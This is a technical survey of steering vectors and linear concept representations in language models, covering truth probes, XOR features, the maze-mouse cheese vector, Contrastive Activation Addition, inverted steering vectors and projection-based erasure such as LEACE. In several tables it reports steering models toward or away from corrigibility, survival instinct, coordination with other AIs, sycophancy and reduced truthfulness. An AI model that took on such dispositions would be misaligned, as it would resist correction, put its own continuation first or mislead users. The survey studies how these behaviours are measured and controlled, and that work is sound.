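Truth directions also carry over to some compound statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single facts in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All scored above 0.5 on both, though they did worse with "or" on three of the six topics. Poulis and colleagues had good results with pairs of facts about cities joined by "and".

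Their probes generalized poorly when the statements required counting. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction.

A model's success on "and" and "or" is weaker evidence of logic than it looks, because the model may ignore the joining word and just count how many of the two facts are true.

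| Facts | Sum | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true | 1 | False | True |
| Neither true | 0 | False | False |

In each of the last two columns, every true statement has a higher sum than every false one. AUROC measures only the ranking within a test set, so this model would score 1 on both sets without representing "and" or "or". A stricter test would join a true fact and a false one with "and", then with "or", and check whether the activation moves from the false side of a fixed boundary to the true side.

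### Does "A and B" have a direction of its own?

The same question arises for concepts such as a happy tone and weddings. Let h₀ be the average activation for texts with neither concept, h_A and h_B the averages for texts with only one, and h_AB the average for texts with both. If the model stores the pair as a sum, then h_AB = h₀ + (h_A − h₀) + (h_B − h₀). Anything left over is

r = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀.

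Suppose the four averages are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Then r = (0, 0, 1). Adding the "happy" and "wedding" vectors to a neutral text gives (1, 1, 0), but happy wedding texts average (1, 1, 1). If later layers need the 1 in the third position to produce, for example, the conventions of a wedding toast, adding the two vectors won't produce them. A vector computed directly from texts with both concepts would have that 1.

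Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, tested for such leftovers in a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two features is present. A probe can read "and" and "or" even when nothing is left over. If the activations are (0, 0) for neither feature, (1, 0) for A alone, (0, 1) for B alone and (1, 1) for both, adding the two numbers gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. A cut-off of 1.5 then picks out "A and B", and a cut-off of 0.5 picks out "A or B".

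Both probes use the same direction and differ only in the cut-off. A steering vector has a direction and a length but no cut-off, so vector arithmetic gives "and" and "or" the same vector.

A linear probe can't read XOR from this layout. The two corners that should score high have the same total as the two that should score low, as with the king and the woman in the jester example. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear probe gets 75% right by computing "or", which is wrong when both features are present. If a linear probe does much better, the model has stored something beyond the sum of the two features.

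Marks expected models not to represent the XOR of two unrelated features, such as whether a text ends in "banana" and whether the word before it is "true". Rohin Shah had argued that they do. Marks ran the experiment on Llama-2-13B to refute Shah, but concluded that Shah was right.

In replies to the post, readers disputed how strong and how general the effect is. One researcher tested another model on Amazon reviews, combining each review's sentiment with whether the name Alice or Bob came before it. Probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%, which a probe would get by computing only "or". Another reader reported that probes on the very small Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at only one of the training stages examined.

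A more basic objection is that readable XORs could be accidental. The same neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) help to compute many features. If some of them are also computing B, they may write A a little differently, and a probe can detect a small difference if it is systematic. The leftover r would then be real but have no function. A model also lacks the capacity for a separate direction for every combination, because 20 features have about a million XORs, counting combinations of any size.

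XOR is useful for "not", however. A simple statement about a city is true if either the city and country belong together or the sentence contains "not", but not both. Truth is therefore the XOR of association and negation. This fits the layer-by-layer results, in which early layers mostly reflect association and later ones mostly reflect truth. It is still unclear whether the general truth direction is a basic feature or a mixture of others. When a reader asked about this in a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger replied that the direction's success on new topics and sentence types was encouraging but could not rule out a mixture.

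### Categories and their parts

Unlike truth, a concept such as "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the linear representation hypothesis to such concepts by giving each one its own vector instead of a direction between two opposites. They tested the idea in Google's Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In their account, alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle extended to more dimensions. The vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular part, m, so mammal = animal + m.

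This gives addition a logical meaning, because the vector for "mammal" contains the one for "animal", just as being a mammal implies being an animal. But it creates a problem for subtraction. Let animal be (1, 0), mammal (1, 1) and bird (1, −1). The changes in an activation's dot product with each concept are then as follows:

| Subtracted vector | Mammal | Bird | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal, (1, 1) | −2 | 0 | −1 |
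| Only the part specific to mammals, (0, 1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Subtracting the whole mammal vector pushes the model away from animals in general. Someone who wants an animal that isn't a mammal should subtract only m, the part specific to mammals. Finding m requires knowing the animal vector too.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence for this geometry, arguing that the perpendicular parts and simplex shapes arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, and any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Finding four animal classes at the corners of a tetrahedron is therefore weak evidence of how the model organises animals.

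### Reading a direction and using it

A probe shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew could make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle would not believe those forecasts or invest by them. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

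Marks and Tegmark did this with claims about Spanish words. Each prompt ended with "This statement is:", and the model had to answer TRUE or FALSE. They added a truth vector to the activations at the end of false claims and subtracted it at the end of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model judged the altered claims as confidently as real claims of the other kind. The results for Llama-2-13B were:

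| Examples used for the vector | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression classified the Spanish claims about as well as the difference of means but produced much weaker steering vectors. Including negations helped both methods, as expected if the polarity part cancels. The vector in the last row came from non-factual text whose final word was either likely or unlikely, so part of the effect may come from how plausible a claim is.

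Opposite examples did not always help either. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the difference-of-means probe more accurate on the Spanish claims but cut the false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

The direction that separates true from false in the most contexts may also be a poor one for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. They found directions that separated true from false in all five, and others that did so in only one. Steering along a direction specific to one kind raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it.

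The same could hold for compound concepts. Even if a probe can read "happy and about weddings" from a separate direction, a developer still has to add that direction to the model's activations and count how many outputs have both traits. If it produces no more such outputs than the sum of the "happy" and "weddings" vectors does, the part of the direction missing from that sum is of no use for steering.

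## Does subtracting a steering vector produce the opposite behaviour?

In an early test using a simulated mouse in a maze, adding and subtracting a steering vector did not have roughly equal and opposite effects. If minus means "not", subtracting a vector should undo or reverse what adding it does. In the simplest case, subtracting it would weaken a behaviour by about as much as adding it strengthens the behaviour.

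### A mouse that ignored cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. At each step, it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses the mouse's next move. Another team had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right diverge, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

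To compute a "cheese vector", the researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. They recorded 32,768 activations about halfway through the network and took the difference. They then subtracted this difference at every step the mouse took. Arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee this will work, because the activations change as the mouse moves.

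Over 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese where the routes split, but adding the vector made no difference. In a blog post of the same name, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report that adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so disruption alone can't explain the effect of subtracting the vector.

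A second vector had the reverse problem. In *Maze-solving agents*, Alex Turner (2023) edited a maze so that a path led all the way to its top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner, even in other mazes. Subtracting it did little, and Turner did not know why.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the cheese vector changes what the network perceives. Subtracting it would signal to later layers that there is no cheese at a certain spot, while adding it would signal that there is definitely cheese there, which is information those layers already have. A reader of Turner's post similarly suggested that the top-right vector makes the network register an open path to the corner.

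Together, these proposals could explain both results. When cheese is visible, the network's activations already contain a signal for it, so a vector can remove that signal but can hardly add to it. In a maze with no path to the top-right corner, there is no path signal to remove, so a vector can only add one. If this is right, subtracting the top-right vector should work better in mazes that do have such a path, but the published averages don't show those mazes separately.

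Other results fit this account. The mouse missed the cheese in about 29% of the mazes where the routes split, so it could have sought cheese more often. The limit therefore seems to lie in how the network registers cheese, not in how often the mouse can choose it. A stronger cheese signal does have an effect if it points to a new place. When Mini and colleagues raised a single activation that tracks the cheese's position, the mouse often went to the matching spot, although no cheese was there.

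The cheese vector also worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A mouse that had stopped wanting cheese would ignore it anywhere. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the mouse's behaviour as actually removing the cheese, though in a few it didn't. One commenter on the blog post argued that changing where an agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its motivation, since any motivation is built from such parts. This matters for the algebraic value-editing conjecture, Turner's proposal that similar arithmetic could change a model's values.

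Not all such networks show this one-sidedness. Adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in a sister network trained with cheese in a 6×6 block, although Turner reports this for only one maze. In the same maze, adding the vector to the 5×5 network did not increase cheese-seeking.

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, and Turner describes the combination as "roughly additive". But this is an easy test, because a mouse that ignores the cheese is already more likely to head for the top right. A harder test would be to combine two vectors that pull the mouse to different places.

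### Plus and minus in language models

The main early evidence for symmetry in language models comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). They used questions with two possible answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Each question appeared twice, with only the final answer letter changed, and the steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two versions. They added this vector with a coefficient of 1 or −1 at every token after the user's prompt.

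They tested seven behaviours and concluded that adding the vector increased each one and subtracting it decreased each one, but their detailed results are less consistent. In the table below, the multiple-choice figures are the average probabilities that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the target answer. The figures for written answers are GPT-4's ratings of how strongly the 7-billion-parameter version showed the behaviour.

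| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Written, −1 | Written, 0 | Written, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopia (preferring rewards now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
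| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

On the multiple-choice questions, adding and subtracting the vectors moved six of the seven behaviours in opposite directions, but both slightly reduced sycophancy. In written answers, five behaviours moved in opposite directions, refusal hardly changed, and coordination with other AIs rose in both cases. Each figure averages only 50 questions, so the small differences may be noise.

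Even when adding a vector increased a behaviour and subtracting it reduced the behaviour, the two effects were rarely the same size. On the multiple-choice questions, adding the vector raised five behaviours by more than subtracting it lowered them. For coordination with other AIs, the average probability started at 0.22, and adding the vector raised it by 0.17 while subtracting lowered it by only 0.02. The gap remains if we convert the averages to log-odds, which have no floor. The rise is then 0.82 and the fall 0.12, so the gap isn't explained by the probability having less room to fall than to rise.

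Subtraction usually had a larger effect when the model already showed more of the behaviour. Without special instructions, subtracting the myopia vector lowered the probability of a myopic answer from 0.49 to 0.44. With a system prompt instructing the model to be myopic, subtraction lowered it from 0.81 to 0.48. Five of the seven behaviours followed this pattern, with hallucination and refusal as the exceptions. Similarly, subtracting the cheese vector worked in the maze experiment because cheese was present.

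A later test found much less regularity. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Contrastive Activation Addition on three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question included a wrong opinion from the user, and the researchers counted how often the model gave the honest answer or the one the user suggested. They measured consistency with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a behaviour always rises with the steering setting, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no steady trend. The average over nine combinations of model and dataset was −0.12.

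In Google's Gemma 2 9B, reversing the sign of the coefficient reversed the effect at moderate strengths but not at extreme ones. On one set of claims, the model gave honest answers 39% of the time without steering. A coefficient of 120 toward sycophancy cut this to 13%, and a coefficient of −80 raised it to 48%. But at −180, honesty fell to 29%. On mathematics problems, coefficients of 180 and −180 gave identical results, with 46% of answers honest and 19% sycophantic. The failure at extreme coefficients fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that very strong steering overrides the prompt. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering had almost no effect on the same set of claims at any coefficient.

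Chen and colleagues got much better control by multiplying instead of adding. They found the 100 or 150 directions that captured most of the variation in the differences between paired sycophantic and honest examples, then multiplied an activation's component in those directions by β² and the rest by β, where β is a positive number. Values above 1 made the models more honest and values below 1 made them more sycophantic, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The method is sensitive to the choice of exponents, and none of the others they tried gave a correlation above 0.48. They don't claim to know why it works, but it shows that a model can be steered in both directions without adding and subtracting one vector.

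### Inputs that respond in reverse

Steering can raise an average even if it pushes many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if adding it makes the target answer less likely.

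On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. In some cases, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero. A vector like this is worse than a weak one, because a developer who subtracts it to suppress a behaviour will encourage the behaviour on every question with a negative slope.

The answer format was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B" and, where it applied, "Yes" as often as "No". Some vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word. One corrigibility vector worked better when it was "B", and a vector for a model's awareness of being an AI worked better when it was "A". These biases explained much of the variation on some datasets but little on others. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, which suggests that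 the difficulty comes largely from the behaviours or the questions about them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a geometric cause. They tested 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 to test it. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

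Datasets whose training pairs agreed more closely with one another had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Each pair of examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. If two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which points in roughly the same direction as both. If two pairs give (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the average is (1, 0), which points in the opposite direction to the second pair's vector. Adding this average to a new question similar to the second pair would move the activation away from the target answer.

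A related predictor was how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour were along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. The absolute size of the gap may matter less. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering. The two results are compatible, because even a large gap doesn't separate the groups well if the activations within each group are scattered more widely still.

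More data would probably not fix the reversals. With 200 to 500 training examples, vectors computed from different samples of the same dataset were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Changing the prompts used to compute the vector changed its direction much more (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86), but didn't consistently improve steering.

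In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that a fixed shift is too simple for many behaviours. A model may represent a behaviour in different directions in different contexts, or inputs may need shifts of very different sizes. Choosing the right sign would not fully solve either problem. The experiments used one fairly old model and two-answer questions, so the share of reversals could differ in current models or in free text.

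### Vectors that work backwards on average

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that work backwards. Adding one makes the model express a concept less, and subtracting it makes the model express the concept more, even though texts with the concept score higher along the vector. Braun and colleagues' results suggest a simple safeguard of using only vectors that separate examples with a concept from those without it, but these vectors pass that check.

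A reliable sign of something can also work against it, which may explain this result. Fire engines, for example, are a good indicator of fire, but sending more of them puts the fire out. A model could have a component that activates when a concept is present and counteracts it, perhaps because the model learned in training to suppress that behaviour. Torop and colleagues don't establish whether this is the reason.

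They computed a difference of means for the output of each attention head. They call the result an inverted steering vector if it meets three conditions over a range of coefficients that leaves the model's answers intact:

- **Detection:** it separates examples with the concept from examples without it. In the experiments, this meant an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness.
- **Effect:** the highest average concept score reached with negative coefficients is well above the lowest reached with positive ones.
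- **Consistency:** the concept score tends to fall as the coefficient rises, with a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower.

A regular steering vector meets the same detection condition and has the opposite effect. Neither definition requires positive and negative coefficients to have equal and opposite effects. If negative coefficients raise the concept score by 0.5 and positive ones don't change it, the vector still gets an effect score of 0.5.

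Torop and colleagues tested five concepts (corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness) on three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B). For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they steered every head that detected the concept well, one at a time, on multiple-choice questions. They kept the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones from each combination, 45 of each in total, and measured them again on new questions.

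One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected the concept almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, but its rank correlation was −1, so the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell every time the coefficient rose. Because the researchers selected the strongest cases, the experiment shows that inverted vectors occur in all three models but doesn't establish what share of heads have them.

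Choosing the sign requires information beyond the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves a similar result. In its mathematical model, different mixtures of underlying concepts can produce the same difference vector, and steering along that vector strengthens the target concept in some mixtures and weakens it in others. So no formula that uses only the difference vector and the steering vector can always predict which effect steering will have.

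Torop and colleagues get the extra information from later layers. Their test has four steps:

1. Steer one head and run the model on a question, stopping before it writes an answer.
2. In each later head that detects the concept well, measure how much the output's dot product with that head's own concept vector changes. Divide the average change by the usual spread of these dot products.
3. Repeat this with several coefficients and find the slope of the change against the coefficient.
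4. Average the slopes over all the later heads.

Suppose coefficients of −2, −1, 1 and 2 change the reading in a later head by 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 times its usual spread. The slope is −0.5, so adding the vector makes this head respond as if the concept were less present. The vector is therefore probably inverted.

The average slope separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Classifying a vector as inverted when its average slope was negative was correct 81% of the time. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUROC rose to 0.99. The test is also fast because the model doesn't have to generate text. For corrigibility in Gemma, it took about 3 seconds per coefficient, compared with nearly 3 minutes to generate the answers. Torop and colleagues treat the slope as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation of it.

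They then used the test to correct an existing method, Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept and gives them all the same sign. Any heads with inverted vectors therefore work against the others. The corrected version reverses the sign for every head with a negative average slope. The researchers tested both versions on written answers, trying to strengthen and to weaken each concept in each model, for a total of 30 experiments. They chose the number of heads and the coefficient separately for each version.

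The correction improved the result in 27 of the 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. It helped in all 20 experiments with Gemma and Olmo and in 7 of the 10 with Qwen. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Gemma. Gemma's truthfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1, show the change most clearly:

| Method | Aim: more truthful | Aim: less truthful |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
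| Same sign for every head | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Corrected signs | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With the same sign for every head, trying to make the model less truthful made it slightly more truthful. With corrected signs, trying to raise truthfulness increased it by 0.11, and trying to lower it decreased it by 0.06. Some apparent failures of negation may therefore come from mixing vectors whose signs disagree.

The study covers individual heads, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition changes the whole residual stream at one layer. A vector in the residual stream combines contributions from many heads, some of which may have inverted vectors. It is unclear how often the combined vector is inverted too.

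### Three failures that need different remedies

Subtraction can fail because it has no effect, because it reverses the intended effect on some inputs, or because it reverses the effect on average. A single summary number can hide the difference. In this invented example, a vector's effect on the target answer's logit is measured for two inputs at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1:

| Pattern | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average slope |
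|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Subtraction has no effect | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 1 |
| Reversal on some inputs | −3, 0, 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| Reversal on average | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

The first three rows have the same average slope, but only the first is a success. Testing whether subtraction works therefore requires measuring the effects of adding and subtracting the vector separately, and checking individual inputs.

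Changing a steering vector's sign helps only if the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on average. If it has the opposite effect on only some inputs, changing the sign corrects those but reverses the effect on the rest. Correcting all of them would require the sign to depend on the input, which is impossible for a fixed vector with a fixed coefficient.

A subtraction that has no effect has failed as "not" only if the concept was present to begin with. For example, subtracting a flattery vector should make a flattering reply less flattering, but a plain reply can stay plain because it is already "not flattering". The gradient for the complement also shrinks toward zero when the reply already meets that condition. Leaving the plain reply unchanged is a failure only if the developer wanted the opposite of flattery, such as harsh criticism. By this standard, the mouse that walked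 past the cheese was a fairly good example of "not", since it ignored the cheese without running away from it.

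## Is removing a direction a better "not" than subtracting it?

Subtracting a steering vector changes every activation by the same amount, whereas projection removal takes out only the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction. Using projection removal as a "not" is about two decades older than activation steering and comes from research on search engines, whose users sometimes want to exclude a topic.

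### Orthogonal negation in document search

Someone interested in spiders might search for "web NOT internet". In the early 2000s, most search engines answered by finding documents that matched "web" and then discarding those that contained the word "internet". Pages about browsers and modems could still get through. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, changed the query instead. In this kind of search, words and documents are vectors, and the documents most similar to the query come first. For a query a and an unwanted term b, Widdows defined

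a NOT b = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b.

The fraction is the number of copies of b to subtract. The result is orthogonal (perpendicular) to b, so its dot product with b is zero. For example, let "web" be (1, 2), where the first number is for spiders and the second is for computing, and let "internet" be (0, 1). The fraction is 2, so "web NOT internet" is (1, 0). Subtracting "internet" only once would leave (1, 1), which still matches pages about computing. Subtracting it three times would give (1, −1), which ranks those pages below pages about cookery. Widdows's formula gives both kinds of page a score of zero.

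The formula cut the occurrence of synonyms and near neighbours of the unwanted terms by up to 76% compared with keyword filtering. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (Widdows, Kitto and Cohen, 2021) illustrates why with the word "suit", whose vector mixes the garment and the lawsuit. Removing the "lawsuit" direction also removes what "suit" shares with other legal terms. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) gives the similar example of removing "music" from "rock".

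The 76% figure counts unwanted words, so it doesn't show whether people found more of what they wanted. Basile, Caputo and Semeraro measured this in a 2011 experiment, which Widdows and colleagues cite. They averaged the vectors of five relevant documents, removed the direction of one irrelevant document, and ranked the results again by similarity to the resulting vector. This improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 10.8%. With 40 relevant and 40 irrelevant documents, the gain was 66%, though some of it probably came from the relevant documents rather than the negation.

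Widdows took the operation from quantum logic, which Birkhoff and von Neumann introduced in 1936. A concept in quantum logic is a line or plane through zero, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Its negation is everything perpendicular to it, rather than everything outside it as in ordinary logic, where concepts are sets. Most points therefore belong to neither the concept nor its negation. If "happy" lies along (1, 0), an activation at (−1, 1) is not perpendicular to it and so doesn't count as "not happy", even if the text is sad. This "not" means "irrelevant to", so it is closest to leaving mood out of the conversation, one of the three things a person might mean by "not happy".

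Lewis (2020), in *Towards logical negation in compositional distributional semantics*, objects that this makes a word and its negation different kinds of thing, since the word is a vector and its negation is a subspace. The same is true in steering, where "not happy" becomes an operation performed on an activation rather than a vector added to it. Removal does obey the law of repetition that addition breaks, because removing a direction twice has the same effect as removing it once. But undoing a removal requires a record of what it deleted, whereas adding the vector back at the same layer exactly reverses a subtraction.

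### What people mean by "not a dog"

Requiring the result to be irrelevant to the negated concept is often too strict. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues point out in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (2017) that someone who is Italian but not Roman still has a lot in common with Romans, such as speaking Italian. For example, let Italian be (1, 0) and Roman be (1, 1). Removing the Roman direction from Italian gives (0.5, −0.5) for "Italian NOT Roman". Its dot product with Roman is zero, as intended, but its dot product with Italian has also fallen, from 1 to 0.5.

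In conversation, "This is not a dog" suggests that the thing is a wolf or a cat. It hardly suggests a screwdriver, although a screwdriver is just as much "not a dog" in logic. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this by pairing 50 nouns with possible alternatives, which gave 2,649 pairs. At least ten people rated the plausibility of each pair from 1 to 5 in two sentences, one beginning "This is not an X" and the other "There is no X here", and each ending with the alternative. After dropping the pairs on which the raters disagreed too much, the median ratings included the following:

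| Alternative | Example | "This is not an X" | "There is no X here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close in word-vector space | lizard, iguana | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Free association | giraffe, trees | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Broader category | trumpet, instrument | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated | broccoli, firm | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The similarity of the two word vectors predicted the ratings almost as well as the researchers estimated any method could. Everyday negation therefore favours concepts similar to the excluded one, while orthogonal negation removes whatever they share with it. Which is better depends on the purpose. If a pet shop has run out of dogs, its chatbot should suggest a similar pet, such as a cat, but someone with a phobia of dogs may want to avoid reading about wolves too.

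To get the cats, we would have to remove only what is specific to dogs and keep what makes them pets. Excluding mammals without excluding all animals likewise means removing only what is specific to mammals. Kruszewski and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, in which "not blue" keeps the features that make blue a colour and changes only those that make it blue. They see no way to find such features at scale. They suggest treating negation as a function that produces a probability distribution over what is likely to follow, instead of as a vector.

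### Subtracting, removing and gating

Negating a concept by removing its direction can treat the direction's two sides alike or differently. Suppose two activations are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and the concept vector is w = (1, 0). The first number is positive for happy texts and negative for sad ones, and the second represents the topic.

| Intervention | Formula | Happy, (3, 1) | Sad, (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
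| Subtraction | h − 2w | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Projection removal | h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gated removal | h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) w | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Subtraction leaves the happy text somewhat happy and makes the sad one sadder. A coefficient of −3 would bring the happy text to zero but make the sad one sadder still. Projection removal brings both texts to zero, so it makes the sad text less sad. That would be sensible if the request were to leave mood out, but strange if it were for text that isn't happy.

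Gated removal is the best match for the complement because it changes only the happy text. Like the gradient for the complement, it stops when the concept is gone. The gate here depends on the same direction that gated removal takes out, but it could also depend on something else, such as the topic, which would make the exclusion conditional.

Subtraction can still be more accurate when a concept is present in a known amount. Suppose "happy" is (1, 0), "wedding" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation for a happy wedding speech is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting "happy" leaves exactly the wedding vector. Projection removal, whether gated or not, leaves (0, 0.8), because it also deletes the part of "wedding" that points the same way as "happy". The dot product with "wedding" is then 0.64 instead of 1, so the speech is less about weddings than it should be.

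Removal also shortens an activation. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses activations of length 1. It compares "suppression", which shrinks the component along a concept, with "repulsion", which rotates the activation away from the concept and keeps its length. If the concept is the first number in (0.6, 0.8), fully suppressing it gives (0, 0.8), while rotating the activation until it is perpendicular to the concept gives (0, 1). Normalisation in a language model similarly scales up what is left after a removal, which could greatly amplify minor features if the concept made up most of the activation.

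### Zero may not mean "absent"

Both kinds of removal assume that an activation with no component along w contains none of the concept. But activations need not be centred on zero, because they also contain whatever all texts have in common. Suppose happy texts average 5 along w and texts that aren't happy average 2. Setting a happy text's component to zero then moves it past the texts that aren't happy, the same overshoot that a large negative coefficient causes. Now suppose the averages are −1 and −4. Moving a happy text from −1 to zero makes it happier, and gated removal does nothing because the component is already negative. The difference of means is 3 in both cases, so the problem can't be detected from the steering vector alone.

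The remedy is to measure from a reference point m instead of from zero:

h − ((h − m)·w / ‖w‖²) w.

This is an affine operation, meaning a linear one plus a constant shift. If m is the average of the texts that aren't happy, the formula moves the happy texts to 2 in the first case and to −4 in the second. A gated version would change only activations above that average. What "not" means depends on the choice of m, just as it depends on the choice of examples "without" the concept for a steering vector.

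*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, an affine method that aims to remove information about a concept from activations. It prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Linear detection becomes impossible exactly when the groups of texts with and without the concept have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so both groups then get the same average score. Under the usual ways of penalising errors, giving every text that average score works at least as well as giving texts different scores.

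For a yes/no concept, let d be the difference of means, μ the average of all activations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The LEACE formula then reduces to

h − (s·(h − μ) / s·d) d, where s = Σ⁻¹d.

Ordinary projection along d, measured from μ, has the same form with s = d and also makes the averages equal. LEACE changes the activations less because its s gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons. If d is (1, 1) and the two entries are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4, the average squared change is 1.6 with LEACE and 2.5 with ordinary projection.

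Removing some other direction that separates the groups may not be enough. If the groups' averages differ by (1, 1), deleting the first number still leaves a difference of (0, 1). *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, notes that simple projection often fails to remove a concept completely, and describes a method that repeats the projection until a linear classifier can no longer find the concept. The benchmark still uses simple projection as its main test because it has no coefficient to tune.

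### Erasing a concept is different from avoiding it

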